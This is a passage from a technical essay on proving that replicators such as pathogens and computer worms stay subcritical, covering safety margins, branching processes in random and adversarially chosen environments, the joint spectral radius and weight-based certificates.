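When the error is large, tolerating more harm barely raises the highest acceptable estimate of the multiplication factor. With a possible error of 73 per cent, increasing the tolerated total from 10 to 100 raises it only from 0.52 to 0.57. A developer who wants to operate closer to one would do better to measure the inputs more precisely.

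The error *e* also has to include mistakes that confidence intervals miss. The nuclear minimum of 0.02 came from a record of past errors in data and programs, and other fields could compile a similar record. For measles, anyone with only the estimate of 0.45 would have needed a 60 per cent allowance to cover the other estimate of 0.72. If the tolerated total is ten cases per introduction, the multiplication factor can be at most 0.9, so the highest acceptable estimate is 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56. That leaves a margin below one of 0.44, almost nine times the nuclear margin of 0.05.

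The regulator still has to decide how confident the verifier must be. It can't set this level by averaging the harm over all possible values of the factor, because in an unlimited population the expected total harm is infinite if there is any chance that the true factor is one or more. The usual 95 per cent confidence may be enough for a replicator that is merely a nuisance, but a 5 per cent chance of being wrong is too high for one that could cause a catastrophe.

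Nuclear engineers get much more than 95 per cent confidence in practice, at least against the kinds of error they have measured. In the example with fifty experiments, the administrative margin of 0.05 is about 13 times the standard deviation. For a pathogen whose estimated factor has a standard deviation of 0.1, a margin of 13 standard deviations would be 1.3, so even an estimate of zero would fail. Regulators of such replicators cannot get this much confidence from a margin alone, so they would also need independent protections that still work when the estimate is wrong.

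## When the environment varies by chance: which average has to be below one

A safety margin allows for errors in estimating the factor, but the factor can also change over time. Influenza spreads more easily in winter, and a computer worm spreads faster before people install a patch. If the factor is sometimes above one and sometimes below it, the verifier has to decide which average to limit.

Smith and Wilkinson introduced the standard model for this, the branching process in a random environment, in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments* (1969). Conditions vary randomly from generation to generation, and all units in a generation reproduce independently under the same conditions. Bansaye and Berestycki, in *Large deviations for Branching Processes in Random Environment* (2008), compare this to annual plants, which all face the same weather each year. Smith and Wilkinson assumed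 that each generation's conditions are independent of earlier ones, while Athreya and Karlin, in *On Branching Processes with Random Environments* (1971), also covered conditions that depend on earlier ones.

### Why extinction depends on the geometric mean

Suppose *R* is 2 in good generations and 0.4 in bad ones, and both are equally likely. A good generation followed by a bad one multiplies the population by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so on balance the population shrinks, even though the arithmetic mean of *R* is 1.2. The geometric mean, √0.8 or about 0.89, is the typical growth factor per generation.

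For any given history of conditions, the average size of generation *n* is the product *R*₁*R*₂…*Rₙ*. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the logarithms of the factors, and over a long history this sum is close to *n* times the average of log *R*. If that average is negative, so the geometric mean of *R* is below one, the product shrinks towards zero. Smith and Wilkinson proved that extinction is certain if this average is zero or less. If the average is positive, the chain can survive, except in some unusual cases.

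Bad generations do lasting damage because a chain that has died out cannot benefit from better conditions later. The chance that a chain is still alive is therefore no greater than the smallest value the product has reached so far, as Dyakonova, Vatutin and Sagitov (2011), in *Survival of branching processes in random environments*, point out. (Differences between units alive at the same time are another matter, since their successors add up and do not multiply.)

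### The expected population and the typical one

After 20 generations, the expected population in the example is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times the starting population. In a typical history, with ten good generations and ten bad ones, the population falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about a tenth, of its starting size. The 0.6 per cent of histories with at least 16 good generations account for 77 per cent of the expected value, because each multiplies the population by about 1,700 or more.

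Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, note that the expected population can grow without limit while extinction becomes almost certain. Keiding (1974), in *Extinction and Exponential Growth in Random Environments*, calls this an "apparent paradox". Dyakonova and colleagues warn biologists that averages over many possible histories can mislead, because only one history happens. A regulator still has reason to worry about the histories that favor the replicator, since it does the most harm in those.

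Which average has to be below one therefore depends on what the specification is supposed to guarantee. A geometric mean below one is enough to make extinction nearly certain, but a limit on expected total harm depends on the arithmetic mean. With independent conditions, the expected size of generation *n* is the arithmetic mean to the power of *n*, so the earlier formula for the expected total still holds with the arithmetic mean in place of *R*. The example would satisfy a growth bound of 0.9 on the geometric mean, although its expected total is infinite.

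The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so when conditions are independent, a limit on the arithmetic mean provides both guarantees. When conditions hardly vary, it makes little difference which mean the regulator limits. Keiding's approximation for small fluctuations implies that extinction is certain unless the arithmetic mean exceeds one by more than half the variance of *R*. If *R* has a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold is about 1.02.

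Rare but very favourable conditions make the difference much larger. Suppose *R* is 0.8 in 99 per cent of generations and 30 in the remaining 1 per cent. The geometric mean is 0.83, but the arithmetic mean is 1.09. A verifier who observed 100 generations would have a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the favourable conditions, and in that case would report 0.8 for both averages.

Limiting the probability of a large total is harder than limiting its expected value. The earlier formula for the variance of the total assumed a constant *R*. If *R* varies independently between generations, the variance is finite only if the average of *R*² is also below one. With *R* equal to 1.4 or 0.571, the arithmetic mean is 0.986, but the average of *R*² is 1.14, so the variance is infinite. Starting with more units doesn't even out the risk, because they all go through the same good and bad generations.

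### Strongly, intermediately and weakly subcritical chains

Mathematicians call a chain in a random environment subcritical if the average of log *R* is negative. Afanasyev and later Dekking discovered that such chains can behave in three different ways, according to *Conditional limit theorems for intermediately subcritical branching processes in random environment* (Afanasyev, Böinghoff and colleagues, 2011).

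If we run the same chain many times and pick one unit at random from all those alive in a late generation, its ancestors probably lived through more good generations than usual, because runs with good conditions contribute more units. In the example, five in six of these ancestors' generations were good on average, since each condition is weighted in proportion to its *R*. A chain is strongly subcritical if the average of log *R* over these ancestors' generations is negative, intermediately subcritical if it is zero, and weakly subcritical if it is positive.

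The type of chain determines how quickly the chance of survival falls. For a given history with product *M*, this chance is at most *M* and at most one, so it is also at most *M*^θ for any θ between zero and one. Averaging over independent histories gives

chance of surviving *n* generations ≤ (average of *R*^θ)*ⁿ*

The verifier can choose the θ that makes the right-hand side smallest. For strongly and intermediately subcritical chains this is θ = 1, which gives the arithmetic mean, but for weakly subcritical chains a smaller θ gives a tighter bound. The minimum is also the true long-run rate at which the chance of survival falls. Dekking first proved this for independent draws from a finite set of conditions, and *On the survival probability of a branching process in a random environment* (1997) extended his result to more general environments.

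All the environments in the table have a geometric mean of 0.894. The conditions in each row are equally likely and independent, and the expected total is for one starting unit.

| Possible values of *R* | Arithmetic mean | Type of subcritical chain | Long-run factor for the chance of survival, per generation | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.894 | 0.894 | Strong | 0.894 | 9.5 |
| 1 or 0.8 | 0.900 | Strong | 0.900 | 10 |
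| 1.257 or 0.636 | 0.947 | Intermediate | 0.947 | 19 |
| 1.4 or 0.571 | 0.986 | Weak | 0.969 | 70 |
| 2 or 0.4 | 1.200 | Weak | 0.990 | Infinite |

The chance of survival halves about every six generations in the first row, but eventually only about every 72 generations in the last. A regulator who knew only the geometric mean could therefore badly misjudge how long chains might last.

Strongly subcritical chains behave much like chains with a constant factor. Their chance of survival falls in proportion to their expected size, and the few survivors usually remain small. In the intermediate case, Afanasyev and colleagues found that surviving chains alternate between large populations and bottlenecks of only a few units. Someone counting the units during a bottleneck could easily think the outbreak was nearly over. Weakly subcritical chains survive mainly through unusually favourable histories.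 Their expected size falls more slowly than their chance of survival and may grow.

With several types of unit, each set of conditions has its own next-generation matrix, and growth depends on the product of these matrices. Averaging their spectral radii is not enough to determine growth, because the mix of types left by one generation may multiply unusually well or badly under the next set of conditions. *The survival probability of a weakly subcritical multitype branching process* (2023) distinguishes the same three cases for such chains but gives only a rough estimate of the survival probability in the weakly subcritical case.

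The chance of survival can fall even more slowly if *R* is occasionally enormous. *On the survival of a class of subcritical branching processes* (Bansaye and Vatutin, 2013) describes environments in which it falls only as a power of the number of generations, because a single exceptional generation can keep the chain going. If log *R* averages −0.11, as in the table, that generation would need an *R* of about 70,000 to offset a hundred ordinary ones. A verifier who can show that no unit produces that many successors can rule out such a generation.

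### Long favourable seasons

The extinction criterion is the same when conditions are correlated between generations. *Catastrophe-Dispersion Models in Random and Varying Environments Across Generations* (de Lima and Machado, 2026) restates Athreya and Karlin's version, which requires only that the statistical pattern of conditions stays the same over time and that every condition appears in its true proportion over a long enough history. The paper applies the criterion to colonies that grow until a catastrophe, after which the survivors start new colonies. Here *R* is the number of new colonies per colony, and the average of log *R* still determines whether the colonies can persist.

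The expected population, however, depends heavily on the order of good and bad generations. Suppose conditions in the first example last for ten generations at a time, so that 20 generations contain two seasons, each equally likely to be good or bad. The typical result is still one good season and one bad one, which leaves a tenth of the starting population. But both seasons are good a quarter of the time, and the population grows about a millionfold. This raises the expected population to about 262,000 times the starting one, compared with 38 times for independent generations.

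Correlation can also make the expected total infinite when the arithmetic mean is below one. Let *R* be 1.2 or 0.6 with equal probability, so the arithmetic mean is 0.9, and let each season last the same number of generations. A season of *L* generations multiplies the expected population by (1.2*ᴸ* + 0.6*ᴸ*)/2. If one unit arrives at the start of a season, the expected totals are:

| Generations per season | Growth of the expected population per season | Expected total |
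|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 100 |
| 4 | 1.102 | Infinite |

A regulator who assumed independent generations would expect ten units in every row. Extinction is still certain in all four, because the geometric mean remains 0.85.

In reality, seasons vary in length. Suppose that the current conditions continue into the next generation with probability *p*. The verifier can then treat units in good and bad conditions as two types in a next-generation matrix. On average, a unit in good conditions has 1.2*p* successors that also live in good conditions and 1.2(1 − *p*) that live in bad ones. A unit in bad conditions has 0.6*p* successors in bad conditions and 0.6(1 − *p*) in good ones. By the earlier test for two types, the expected population grows if

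0.72(1 − *p*)² > (1 − 1.2*p*)(1 − 0.6*p*)

This simplifies to *p* > 7/9, which corresponds to seasons that last more than 4.5 generations on average.

Correlation can also reduce the expected total. If good and bad generations alternate, each pair of generations multiplies the population by 0.72. The expected total is then about 7.9 for a chain that starts in a good generation and 5.7 for one that starts in a bad one, both below the total of ten expected when conditions are independent.

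The effect of a season depends on how many generations it lasts. Three months of winter are about 32 generations of influenza, so a factor of 1.2 would multiply cases by about 340 if there were enough susceptible people. Hepatitis C takes about 20 years between infections, so many winters and summers average out within a single generation. A worm with one-minute generations goes through 1,440 of them in a day, so a security hole that stays open overnight is practically permanent. Limiting the worm's average factor over good and bad days therefore provides very little protection.

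### What the verifier needs to know about the conditions

If conditions are independent from one generation to the next, the verifier can estimate both averages from past generations. *Estimation Problems in Branching Processes with Random Environments* (Dion and Esty, 1979) provides estimates and confidence intervals for the mean of *R* and the mean of log *R*. Their precision depends mainly on the number of generations observed, because even a generation with a million units, which gives a very precise estimate of *R* under its own conditions, is only one draw from the possible conditions.

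For the example with factors of 2 and 0.4, log *R* has a mean of −0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.80. Even if the verifier measures *R* perfectly in each generation, they need about 140 independent generations to have a better than even chance that the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for the mean is below zero. If conditions last for ten generations at a time, the verifier needs about 140 seasons, or 1,400 generations.

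When conditions are correlated, the verifier also needs a record of them in chronological order, to see how long favourable periods last and how often one follows another. The frequency of each condition is not enough, because it is the same in every row of the table of seasons. The record must be long enough to include rare favourable periods, and there must be some reason to expect the same pattern in future. Ten years of data on a computer network may be of little use for predicting next year if its owners have just replaced most of the machines.

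Without such a record, the verifier can apply a stricter rule and require *R* to stay below the growth bound in every set of conditions. If *R* never exceeds 0.9, the expected total is at most ten units per starting unit, regardless of the order in which conditions occur. Bansaye and Berestycki also show that sustained exponential growth is far less likely when *R* never exceeds one than when some conditions push it above one, as long as the number of successors does not vary too much. The stricter rule would forbid the replicator with factors of 1.2 and 0.6, even though its expected total is only ten when conditions are independent.

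## When the environment is chosen: how an adversary defeats an averaged bound

An average over conditions is a good guide only if the replicator meets each condition about as often as the verifier assumed. Adversarial environment selection breaks this assumption because an opponent or the replicators themselves choose the place, timing or conditions to raise the multiplication factor. An attacker can release a worm in the network with the oldest software, bacteria can switch to a form that suits their surroundings, and a saboteur can turn off one protection after another. The chain may then grow even though every average the verifier calculated is below one.

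### Choosing where and when to start

Suppose *R* is 0.5 in 95 per cent of places and 3 in the other 5 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 0.625 and the geometric mean is about 0.55, so the replicator satisfies a growth bound of 0.9 by either measure. But a line that starts in a favourable place and stays there triples every generation, growing from one unit to about 59,000 in ten generations.

The average of 0.625 is correct if successors scatter at random over all places. If some stay in the same kind of place as their parent and the rest scatter, the earlier two-type test shows that the population grows once more than 3 in 11 stay. This can happen without an adversary, because the favourable places then form a pocket in which the replicator can sustain itself.

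An adversary makes it much more likely that the replicator reaches the pocket. Suppose lines stay where they start and the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution. A release in a favourable place then escapes 94 per cent of the time, compared with 4.7 per cent for a release in a random place. It would take about 59 random releases to have the same chance of at least one escape as a single release by somebody who knows where to go. A quantity cap that allows ten releases a year might therefore be adequate against accidents but useless against sabotage.

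Timing matters if favourable conditions last. In the earlier example with factors of 2 and 0.4, an opponent who releases one unit at the start of a good season of ten generations can expect about 1,000 units by the end. If conditions changed at random in every generation, choosing the moment of release would help for only one generation.

### Replicators that respond to conditions

Replicators can also adapt to the conditions they meet. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, calculated how much this can add to growth. In their model, a unit's number of successors depends on its type and the current condition, and the unit can take on a type in response to a signal about that condition. They measure growth by the geometric mean because it determines whether the population can survive.

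For example, suppose there are two equally likely conditions and two types of unit. Only units whose type matches the condition survive, and each leaves 1.6 successors. Without a signal, the population does best if half of its units take each type, which gives a factor of 0.8. With a perfect signal, every unit takes the matching type and the factor is 1.6.

For imperfect signals, the result depends on whether all units receive the same signal or each has its own:

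| How often the signal is right | Factor with one shared signal | Factor with separate signals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 90% | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| 100% | 1.60 | 1.60 |

If every unit in a population followed a shared signal, the population would die out the first time the signal was wrong. When the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, the best response is for 90 per cent of units to follow it and 10 per cent to do the opposite. Rivoire and Leibler show that, for a shared signal in this simple model, the gain in growth rate equals the mutual information between signal and condition, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other, so each bit of information doubles the multiplication factor.

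Separate signals help the population more than a shared one. If each unit follows its own signal, about 90 per cent of them are right in every generation and no hedging is necessary. As Rivoire and Leibler point out, the population then has better information than any of its members. In the example, sensors that are right only 63 per cent of the time are enough for growth.

Replicators may not need sensors. If each condition continues into the next generation with probability 0.9, the survivors of one generation are probably suited to the next. If nine in ten successors inherit their parent's type and the rest change, the factor is 1.16, the same as with a shared signal that is right 90 per cent of the time.

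A verifier who tested each type under each condition would find factors of 1.6 and zero, and might report the average of 0.8. For replicators that can respond, a safer calculation takes the highest factor of any type in each condition and averages those, which gives 1.6 here.

The number of possible conditions also limits how much information can raise the factor. With two equally likely conditions, there is only one bit to learn, so even perfect information can at most double it. But this limit is relative to a population that already hedges as well as it can without information. A population whose units were all of one type could gain far more by learning to respond. Rivoire and Leibler also show that if strategies are heritable, the one with the highest geometric mean almost surely comes to dominate in the long run, so it would be unwise to assume that a long-lived population will keep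 responding badly.

When there are several types and conditions change, the long-run growth rate is usually very hard to calculate exactly. Hautphenne and Latouche (2014), in *Lyapunov exponents for branching processes in a random environment*, derive upper and lower limits on it. They obtain the upper limit by using less information in the calculation and the lower limit by using more. In their examples, the upper limit is generally more accurate, which helps because an upper limit on growth is used to prove extinction. Their method assumes that conditions change at random, so it does not cover an adversary who chooses them.

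### Choosing the order of conditions

An opponent who can change conditions repeatedly may be able to make a chain grow even if it would die out under each condition. Suppose a worm spreads from office machines to home machines and back, but never within either group. Each group has a filter. In condition A somebody has turned off the filter that protects home machines, and in condition B the one that protects office machines. The average numbers of successors are:

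| Infected machine | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.8 home machines | 0.1 home machines |
| Home | 0.1 office machines | 1.8 office machines |

The next-generation matrix for condition A has rows (0, 1.8) and (0.1, 0), and the matrix for B has rows (0, 0.1) and (1.8, 0). Both have a spectral radius of √(1.8 × 0.1), or 0.42. If a coin toss picks the condition in each generation, the expected population follows the average of the two matrices, which has a spectral radius of 0.95. The typical population is multiplied by 0.42 per generation. The worm is therefore subcritical in either condition, and also when chance picks between them.

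An opponent can instead alternate the conditions, starting with A and one infected office machine. The worm infects 1.8 home machines on average. The opponent then switches to B, and those machines infect an average of 3.24 office machines. The infected population grows by a factor of 1.8 in every generation and reaches about 357 after ten.

If condition A continues, copies that reach home machines get stuck there because the filter on the way back to the office works, so a good generation for the copies is always followed by a bad one. Alternating the conditions opens each filter just as the copies reach it. The opponent can do this every time, whereas coin tosses would do it for ten generations in a row about once in a thousand attempts.

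The opponent never has to turn off both filters at once. Each failure alone leaves the worm far below the threshold, but a series of single failures makes it grow as fast as if both filters were permanently off. This is a problem for any safety case that checks one failure at a time, as designers of nuclear plants do under the double contingency principle.

### The joint spectral radius

The joint spectral radius is the fastest growth per generation that anyone can force by choosing a matrix from a given set at every step. Rota and Strang introduced it in 1960, according to Jungers (2009), in *The Joint Spectral Radius*. For a set of next-generation matrices, it is

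ρ = lim max ‖*M*₁*M*₂…*Mₙ*‖^(1/*n*)

where the limit is for large *n* and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the *n* matrices from the set. The size ‖…‖ of a product can be its largest row total. This is the expected number of descendants in generation *n* of a single unit, if it is of the type that has the most.

For any *n*, the maximum in this formula is an upper bound on ρ. The spectral radius of any product of *n* matrices, raised to the power 1/*n*, is a lower bound. In the worm example, no row total exceeds 1.8, so ρ is at most 1.8. The product of A and B has a spectral radius of 3.24, whose square root is also 1.8, so ρ is exactly 1.8.

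If ρ is below one, the expected population shrinks to zero under every sequence of conditions. Kozyakin (2015), in *Constructive stability and stabilizability of positive linear discrete-time switching systems*, notes that the reverse is also true, and that the decline is then exponential. For some constants *C* and λ, with λ below one, one unit never has more than *C*λ*ⁿ* expected descendants in generation *n*, so the expected total across all generations is at most *C*/(1 − λ). A regulator who wants to limit total harm also needs to know *C*, because an opponent may be able to produce a large temporary increase before the decline begins.

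### What no algorithm can decide

Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every finite set of matrices with rational entries, whether ρ is at most one. They also proved that no algorithm can always determine whether the products stay within some finite limit. Both results hold even for pairs of matrices.

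Their proof can be retold in terms of a population whose units move between types without multiplying, in a different pattern under each condition. One further condition removes every unit outside a certain group of types, doubles the units inside it, and sends them back to where they started. An opponent can make this population grow only if some sequence of conditions gathers more than half of it in the group at once. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a sequence exists.

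The problem is no easier for next-generation matrices, which have no negative entries. According to *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024), no algorithm can always determine whether ρ exceeds one, even when there are only two matrices and all their entries are positive.

A growth bound requires ρ to be strictly below one, and Blondel and Tsitsiklis left open whether an algorithm could always decide that. *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* (2015) still described the question as unanswered, and *Growth of bilinear maps III* (2022) stated as a conjecture that no such algorithm exists. This question differs from whether ρ is at most one only when ρ is exactly one. If ρ is below one, the upper limit falls below one for some *n*, and if ρ is above one, some product has a spectral radius above one. A computer that checks longer and longer products will therefore eventually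 find out which is true, unless ρ equals one, in which case it may run forever.

A safety margin avoids this difficulty. *It is undecidable whether the growth rate of a given bilinear system* (2022) notes that ρ can be approximated to any accuracy. If the specification only requires the verifier to accept every system with ρ below 0.9 and reject every system with ρ of one or more, the computation always ends with an answer.

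Checking every sequence of conditions may take far too long. With two conditions there are about a million sequences of 20 generations, and with ten there are 10²⁰. Blondel and Tsitsiklis cite a proof that no approximation method runs in polynomial time in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This result concerns the hardest cases, so a verifier may well succeed quickly with a particular system.

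Testing only schedules that repeat, such as day and night, is an unreliable shortcut. *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*, by Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov, proves that there are two 2 × 2 matrices for which every repeating schedule leads to decline, but some schedule that never repeats does not. Here too, ρ is exactly one. With a margin, the danger is more practical, because the verifier can test only finitely many schedules and the worst one may be longer than any of them.

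### When each type's conditions can be chosen separately

The problem becomes much easier if the opponent can choose conditions independently for each type. In the worm example, the opponent can then turn either filter on or off without affecting the other, which makes two more matrices possible. With both filters on, the rows are (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0) and the spectral radius is 0.1. With both off, the rows are (0, 1.8) and (1.8, 0) and the spectral radius is 1.8.

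Blondel and Nesterov studied such sets of matrices in 2009. The joint spectral radius of such a set is the largest spectral radius of any single matrix in it, so an opponent does the most damage by choosing one environment and keeping it constant. Kozyakin shows that this remains true for larger systems that combine such sets in series or in parallel.

The importance weights from the discussion of several types explain why. Suppose each type is weighted by its importance in the constant environment with the largest spectral radius, ρ. No other condition can give a type successors whose combined weight is more than ρ times its own, because using that condition for that type would produce an environment with a larger spectral radius. The weighted population therefore grows by at most a factor of ρ per generation, whatever the order of conditions. By the same reasoning, we can find the worst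 environment by starting with any combination of conditions and repeatedly replacing one type's condition with another that gives its successors a greater combined weight, until no replacement helps.

A constant environment is also the worst case if one condition makes every entry in the matrix at least as large as any other condition would. Regulators use this reasoning in their rule for flooded fuel racks.

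A verifier can always pretend that choices are independent. This can only add matrices to the set, so the result is a safe upper limit on ρ. It costs nothing in the worm example, where the opponent can already force a factor of 1.8 by alternating. In other cases it overstates the danger. In an example of Kozyakin's, with his free parameter set to 0.4, one condition has the rows (0.4, 0.16) and (1, 0.4), and the other has the rows (0.4, 1) and (0.16, 0.4):

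| What the opponent can do | Worm example | Kozyakin's example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep either condition constant | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Blend the two conditions equally | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Alternate the two conditions | 1.80 | 1.16 |
| Choose separately for each type | 1.80 | 1.40 |

If a patch reduced every entry in Kozyakin's example by a fifth, the true ρ would be 0.93, but a verifier who assumed independent choices would calculate 1.12 and reject a subcritical system.

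### Whether worst-case bounds forbid too much

One could object that almost every replicator has a multiplication factor above one in some environment, so a limit on the worst case would forbid nearly all of them, including some that have circulated for years without causing a large outbreak. Such a limit would also assume an opponent who knows all the conditions, can change them at will and never makes a mistake.

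The objection holds if the worst case is taken over every imaginable environment. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by considering only normal and credible abnormal conditions. A worst-case bound for another replicator likewise needs a list of the conditions that an opponent could plausibly create.

But the opponent doesn't need anything close to full control. Suppose that in the worm example the opponent chooses the condition in one generation out of twelve, and a coin toss decides it in the rest. Over twelve generations, the expected population grows by a factor of 1.8 × 0.95¹¹, or about 1.02. If the purpose of an averaged bound is to limit expected harm, a bound close to one can therefore fail against an opponent with very little influence. To make the typical population grow as well, the opponent has to control about three generations in five.

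A reasonable compromise is to take the worst case over everything someone can choose and average over the rest. If the weather affects how a pathogen spreads and an attacker can decide where to release it, the verifier should average over the weather in each place and then apply the growth bound to the worst place. This forbids less than taking the worst case over both place and weather, and it still works if the attacker knows the weather records. But if the attacker can wait for a favourable forecast, the verifier should also take the worst case over the weather at the time of release.

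### Three remedies

Restricting who can choose the environment is the easiest remedy where it works. In the example with favourable places, an opponent who doesn't know which places are favourable is no more dangerous than chance, and one who cannot get into them faces a factor of 0.5. For replicators that respond to signals, the equivalent is to hide or scramble the signals. But secrets leak, and a single insider may be enough to defeat the remedy. It also does little against replicators that inherit their parents' type, because the types that suit the environment survive and multiply without needing a signal.

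The defender may also be able to make choices. Kozyakin (2017), in *Minimax joint spectral radius and stabilizability of discrete-time linear switching control systems*, gives an example in which an opponent multiplies one type by 2 or 3 and divides the other by the same number, and a controller can do the reverse. A controller who knows the opponent's choice can cancel it exactly, but one who has to commit to a schedule in advance cannot prevent growth by a factor of about 1.22 per generation. If the replicator would otherwise be multiplied by 0.9 each generation, it still shrinks at that rate when the controller knows the opponent's choice, but grows by a factor of about 1.10 when the schedule is fixed in advance.

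Bounding the worst reachable environment gives a stronger guarantee than bounding the average. If no type leaves more than 0.9 successors in total under any condition that the opponent can bring about, the bound holds wherever the chain starts, whatever the replicators sense and in whatever order the conditions come. In the example with favourable places, this means reducing *R* from 3 to 0.9 in a twentieth of all places and leaving the rest alone. That may take less effort than a small reduction everywhere, if somebody can find all the favourable places.

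Checking only the extreme conditions is not enough, because a blend can have a spectral radius above one even when each extreme is below it. In the worm example, the two conditions each have a spectral radius of 0.42, but an equal blend of them has 0.95. Vlassis and Jungers (2014), in *Polytopic uncertainty for linear systems*, show that deciding whether any blend of given matrices has a spectral radius above one is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in all cases. The problem is this hard even if the opponent must choose one blend and keep it. The limit on each type's total avoids the problem, because a blend of conditions cannot give a type more successors than the most favourable condition in the blend.

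Limiting how fast conditions can switch works only if the replicator is subcritical under every constant condition, but it may then require few other changes. If each condition in the worm example must last at least two generations, an opponent does best by switching every three generations. Two good generations and one bad one multiply the population by 1.8 × 0.1 × 1.8, or 0.324, which is a factor of 0.69 per generation instead of 1.8.

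Legat, Parrilo and Jungers (2017), in *Certifying unstability of switched systems using sum of squares programming*, study the general problem, in which a diagram shows which conditions may follow which. They note that any such system is equivalent to one with no restrictions on the order, so methods for the ordinary joint spectral radius still apply.

There is also a simpler rule. Suppose that under any constant condition, the expected population after *n* generations is at most *Crⁿ* times its starting size. If each condition lasts at least *L* generations, the growth per generation is at most

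*C*^(1/*L*) × *r*

In the worm example *r* is 0.42 and *C* is 4.24, so for *L* = 2 the rule gives 0.87. This is higher than the true value of 0.69, but the verifier needs only two numbers that hold for every condition and does not have to examine any sequences.

This is more practical when generations are short. If administrators allow filter settings to change only once an hour, a worm with one-minute generations has to survive 60 generations under each setting. Pathogens have generations of days or years, so nobody could hold conditions constant long enough.

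Units that move can also get around a limit on switching. If condition A always holds in one city and condition B in another, a worm that travels between them every generation can grow by a factor of 1.8 even though nobody has changed a setting. The verifier then has to treat machines in the two cities as different types and include the movement between the cities in the matrix.

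## How the bound can be proved in an uncertain model

A verifier cannot check every sequence of environments that an opponent might choose, but can often use a certificate instead. A certificate is a set of numbers with which anyone can confirm, by simple arithmetic, that a bound holds in a given model. The simplest kind assigns each type a positive weight such that, in every permitted environment, the expected total weight of a unit's successors is at most 1 − ε times the unit's own weight, for some fixed ε above zero.

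Winkler and Katoen (2023), in *On Certificates, Expected Runtimes, and Termination in Probabilistic Pushdown Automata*, study certificates for recursive programs that make random choices. They point out that a certificate makes the output of complicated software easier to trust, because only the short program that checks the certificate's numbers has to be correct, however the developer found them.

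### A certificate that works

Suppose a worm infects servers and laptops, and these are the most successors that one infected machine leaves on average:

| Infected machine | Weekday | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 0.3 servers, 0.9 laptops | 0.5 servers, 0.4 laptops |
| Laptop | 0.1 servers, 0.5 laptops | 0.2 servers, 0.3 laptops |

On weekdays a server leaves 1.2 successors, so counting successors doesn't show that the worm is subcritical. But suppose a server has weight 2 and a laptop weight 1. A server's successors then weigh 0.3 × 2 + 0.9 = 1.5 on a weekday and 1.4 at a weekend, at most 75 per cent of the server's own weight. A laptop's successors weigh 0.7 in both cases. The certificate therefore holds with ε = 0.25, and checking it takes four comparisons.

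Let *W*₀ be the total weight of the starting units. The expected weight falls by at least a fraction ε each generation, so the expected total over all generations is at most *W*₀/ε, by the same sum that gave *N*/(1 − *R*) for a single type.

For one infected server, this is 2/0.25 = 8. Since every machine weighs at least 1, the expected total is at most eight machines.

The weights also limit how large the outbreak can get at any one time. A quantity is a supermartingale if its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its current value. If such a quantity is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches a level *c* is at most *W*₀/*c*. This is Ville's inequality, and *SCARCE* (2026) proves it in a few lines. Suppose we stop the chain as soon as its weight reaches *c*. Stopping cannot raise the expected weight, so it stays at or below *W*₀. If the chance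 of reaching *c* is *p*, the expected weight is at least *pc*, so *p* is at most *W*₀/*c*.

For one infected server, the chance that 100 machines are ever infected in the same generation is therefore at most 2 per cent. As *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026) explains, Markov's inequality gives such a limit only for one time fixed in advance. Adding up Markov's limits for all generations would give the weaker limit *W*₀/(ε*c*), or 8 per cent.

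Both results hold even if an opponent watches the outbreak and chooses each environment in response. They also hold if the opponent puts some machines in weekday conditions and others in weekend conditions, because the inequality holds for each machine separately.

Choosing the weights differently gives a tighter limit on the total. Winkler and Katoen use weights that are themselves upper limits on the expected total. Each type's weight must be at least 1 (for the unit itself) plus the expected sum of its successors' weights. In the example, weights of 5.6 for a server and 3.2 for a laptop satisfy this in both environments, so the limit on the expected total from one infected server is 5.6 machines instead of eight. If no weight exceeds *C*, the spectral radius is at most 1 − 1/*C* in every permitted environment.

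### When no weights exist

Now suppose that the worm faces one of two other conditions:

| Infected machine | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 0.5 servers, 0.6 laptops | 0.5 servers |
| Laptop | 0.5 laptops | 0.6 servers, 0.5 laptops |

Under condition A, a server's successors weigh less than the server only if a laptop's weight is less than 0.83 times a server's. Under condition B, a laptop's successors weigh less than the laptop only if a laptop's weight is more than 1.2 times a server's. No weights satisfy both requirements.

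Yet the worm is subcritical under any schedule of conditions that is fixed in advance and applies to all machines. If *x* and *y* are the expected numbers of infected servers and laptops, *x*² + *y*² falls to at most 0.78 times its previous value in every generation, under either condition. The joint spectral radius is about 0.88. This proof does not cover an opponent who can see which machines are infected. Whenever only one machine is infected, that opponent can choose the condition in which that machine leaves 1.1 successors on average.

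*Diagonal stability of a class of discrete-time positive switched systems with delay* (Aleksandrov and Mason, 2017) gives the general rule for when one set of weights works for a finite set of next-generation matrices. Such weights exist exactly when every matrix formed by choosing each row from the corresponding rows in the set has a spectral radius below one. This means the replicator must stay subcritical even if an opponent chooses the environment separately for each type. With 50 types and 1,000 environments, there are 10¹⁵⁰ of these mixed matrices, but the weights only have to satisfy 50,000 inequalities. The inequalities are linear, so they can be solved quickly with linear programming, a standard method.

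If all units must share the same conditions, the verifier may need a more complicated proof. *Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius* describes how to approximate the joint spectral radius of three matrices to 95 per cent accuracy by calculating the spectral radius of a single larger matrix. With ten types, this matrix has 10¹¹ rows.

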